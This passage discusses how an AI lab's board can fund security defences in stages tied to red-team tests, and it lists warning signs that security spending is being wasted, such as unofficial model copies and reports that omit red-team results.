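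The board can release money in stages as the defences pass these tests. Suppose a lab plans to order $1 billion of secure equipment, and there is a 40% chance that the design doesn't work. Spending $50 million on a prototype and letting skilled attackers try to break it would avoid an expected waste of $400 million. For buildings and chips that take years, the stages have to follow engineering milestones, because waiting for a complete test would mean starting too late. A failed test should lead to a decision to repair, replace or abandon the defence. If failure automatically led to a budget cut, the security team would ask for easier tests.

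Wasted money usually leaves traces:

- The lab pays for tools that run on only a small share of its machines, or for posts that stay vacant.
- The same flaw appears in one test after another, as in the Pentagon's weapons tests.
- Temporary exceptions to the rules never expire.
- Researchers keep unofficial copies of models because the approved system is too slow.
- Spending rises every year, but the number of people who can copy the weights doesn't fall.
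- Progress reports count products bought and training courses completed, and leave out how far the last red team got.
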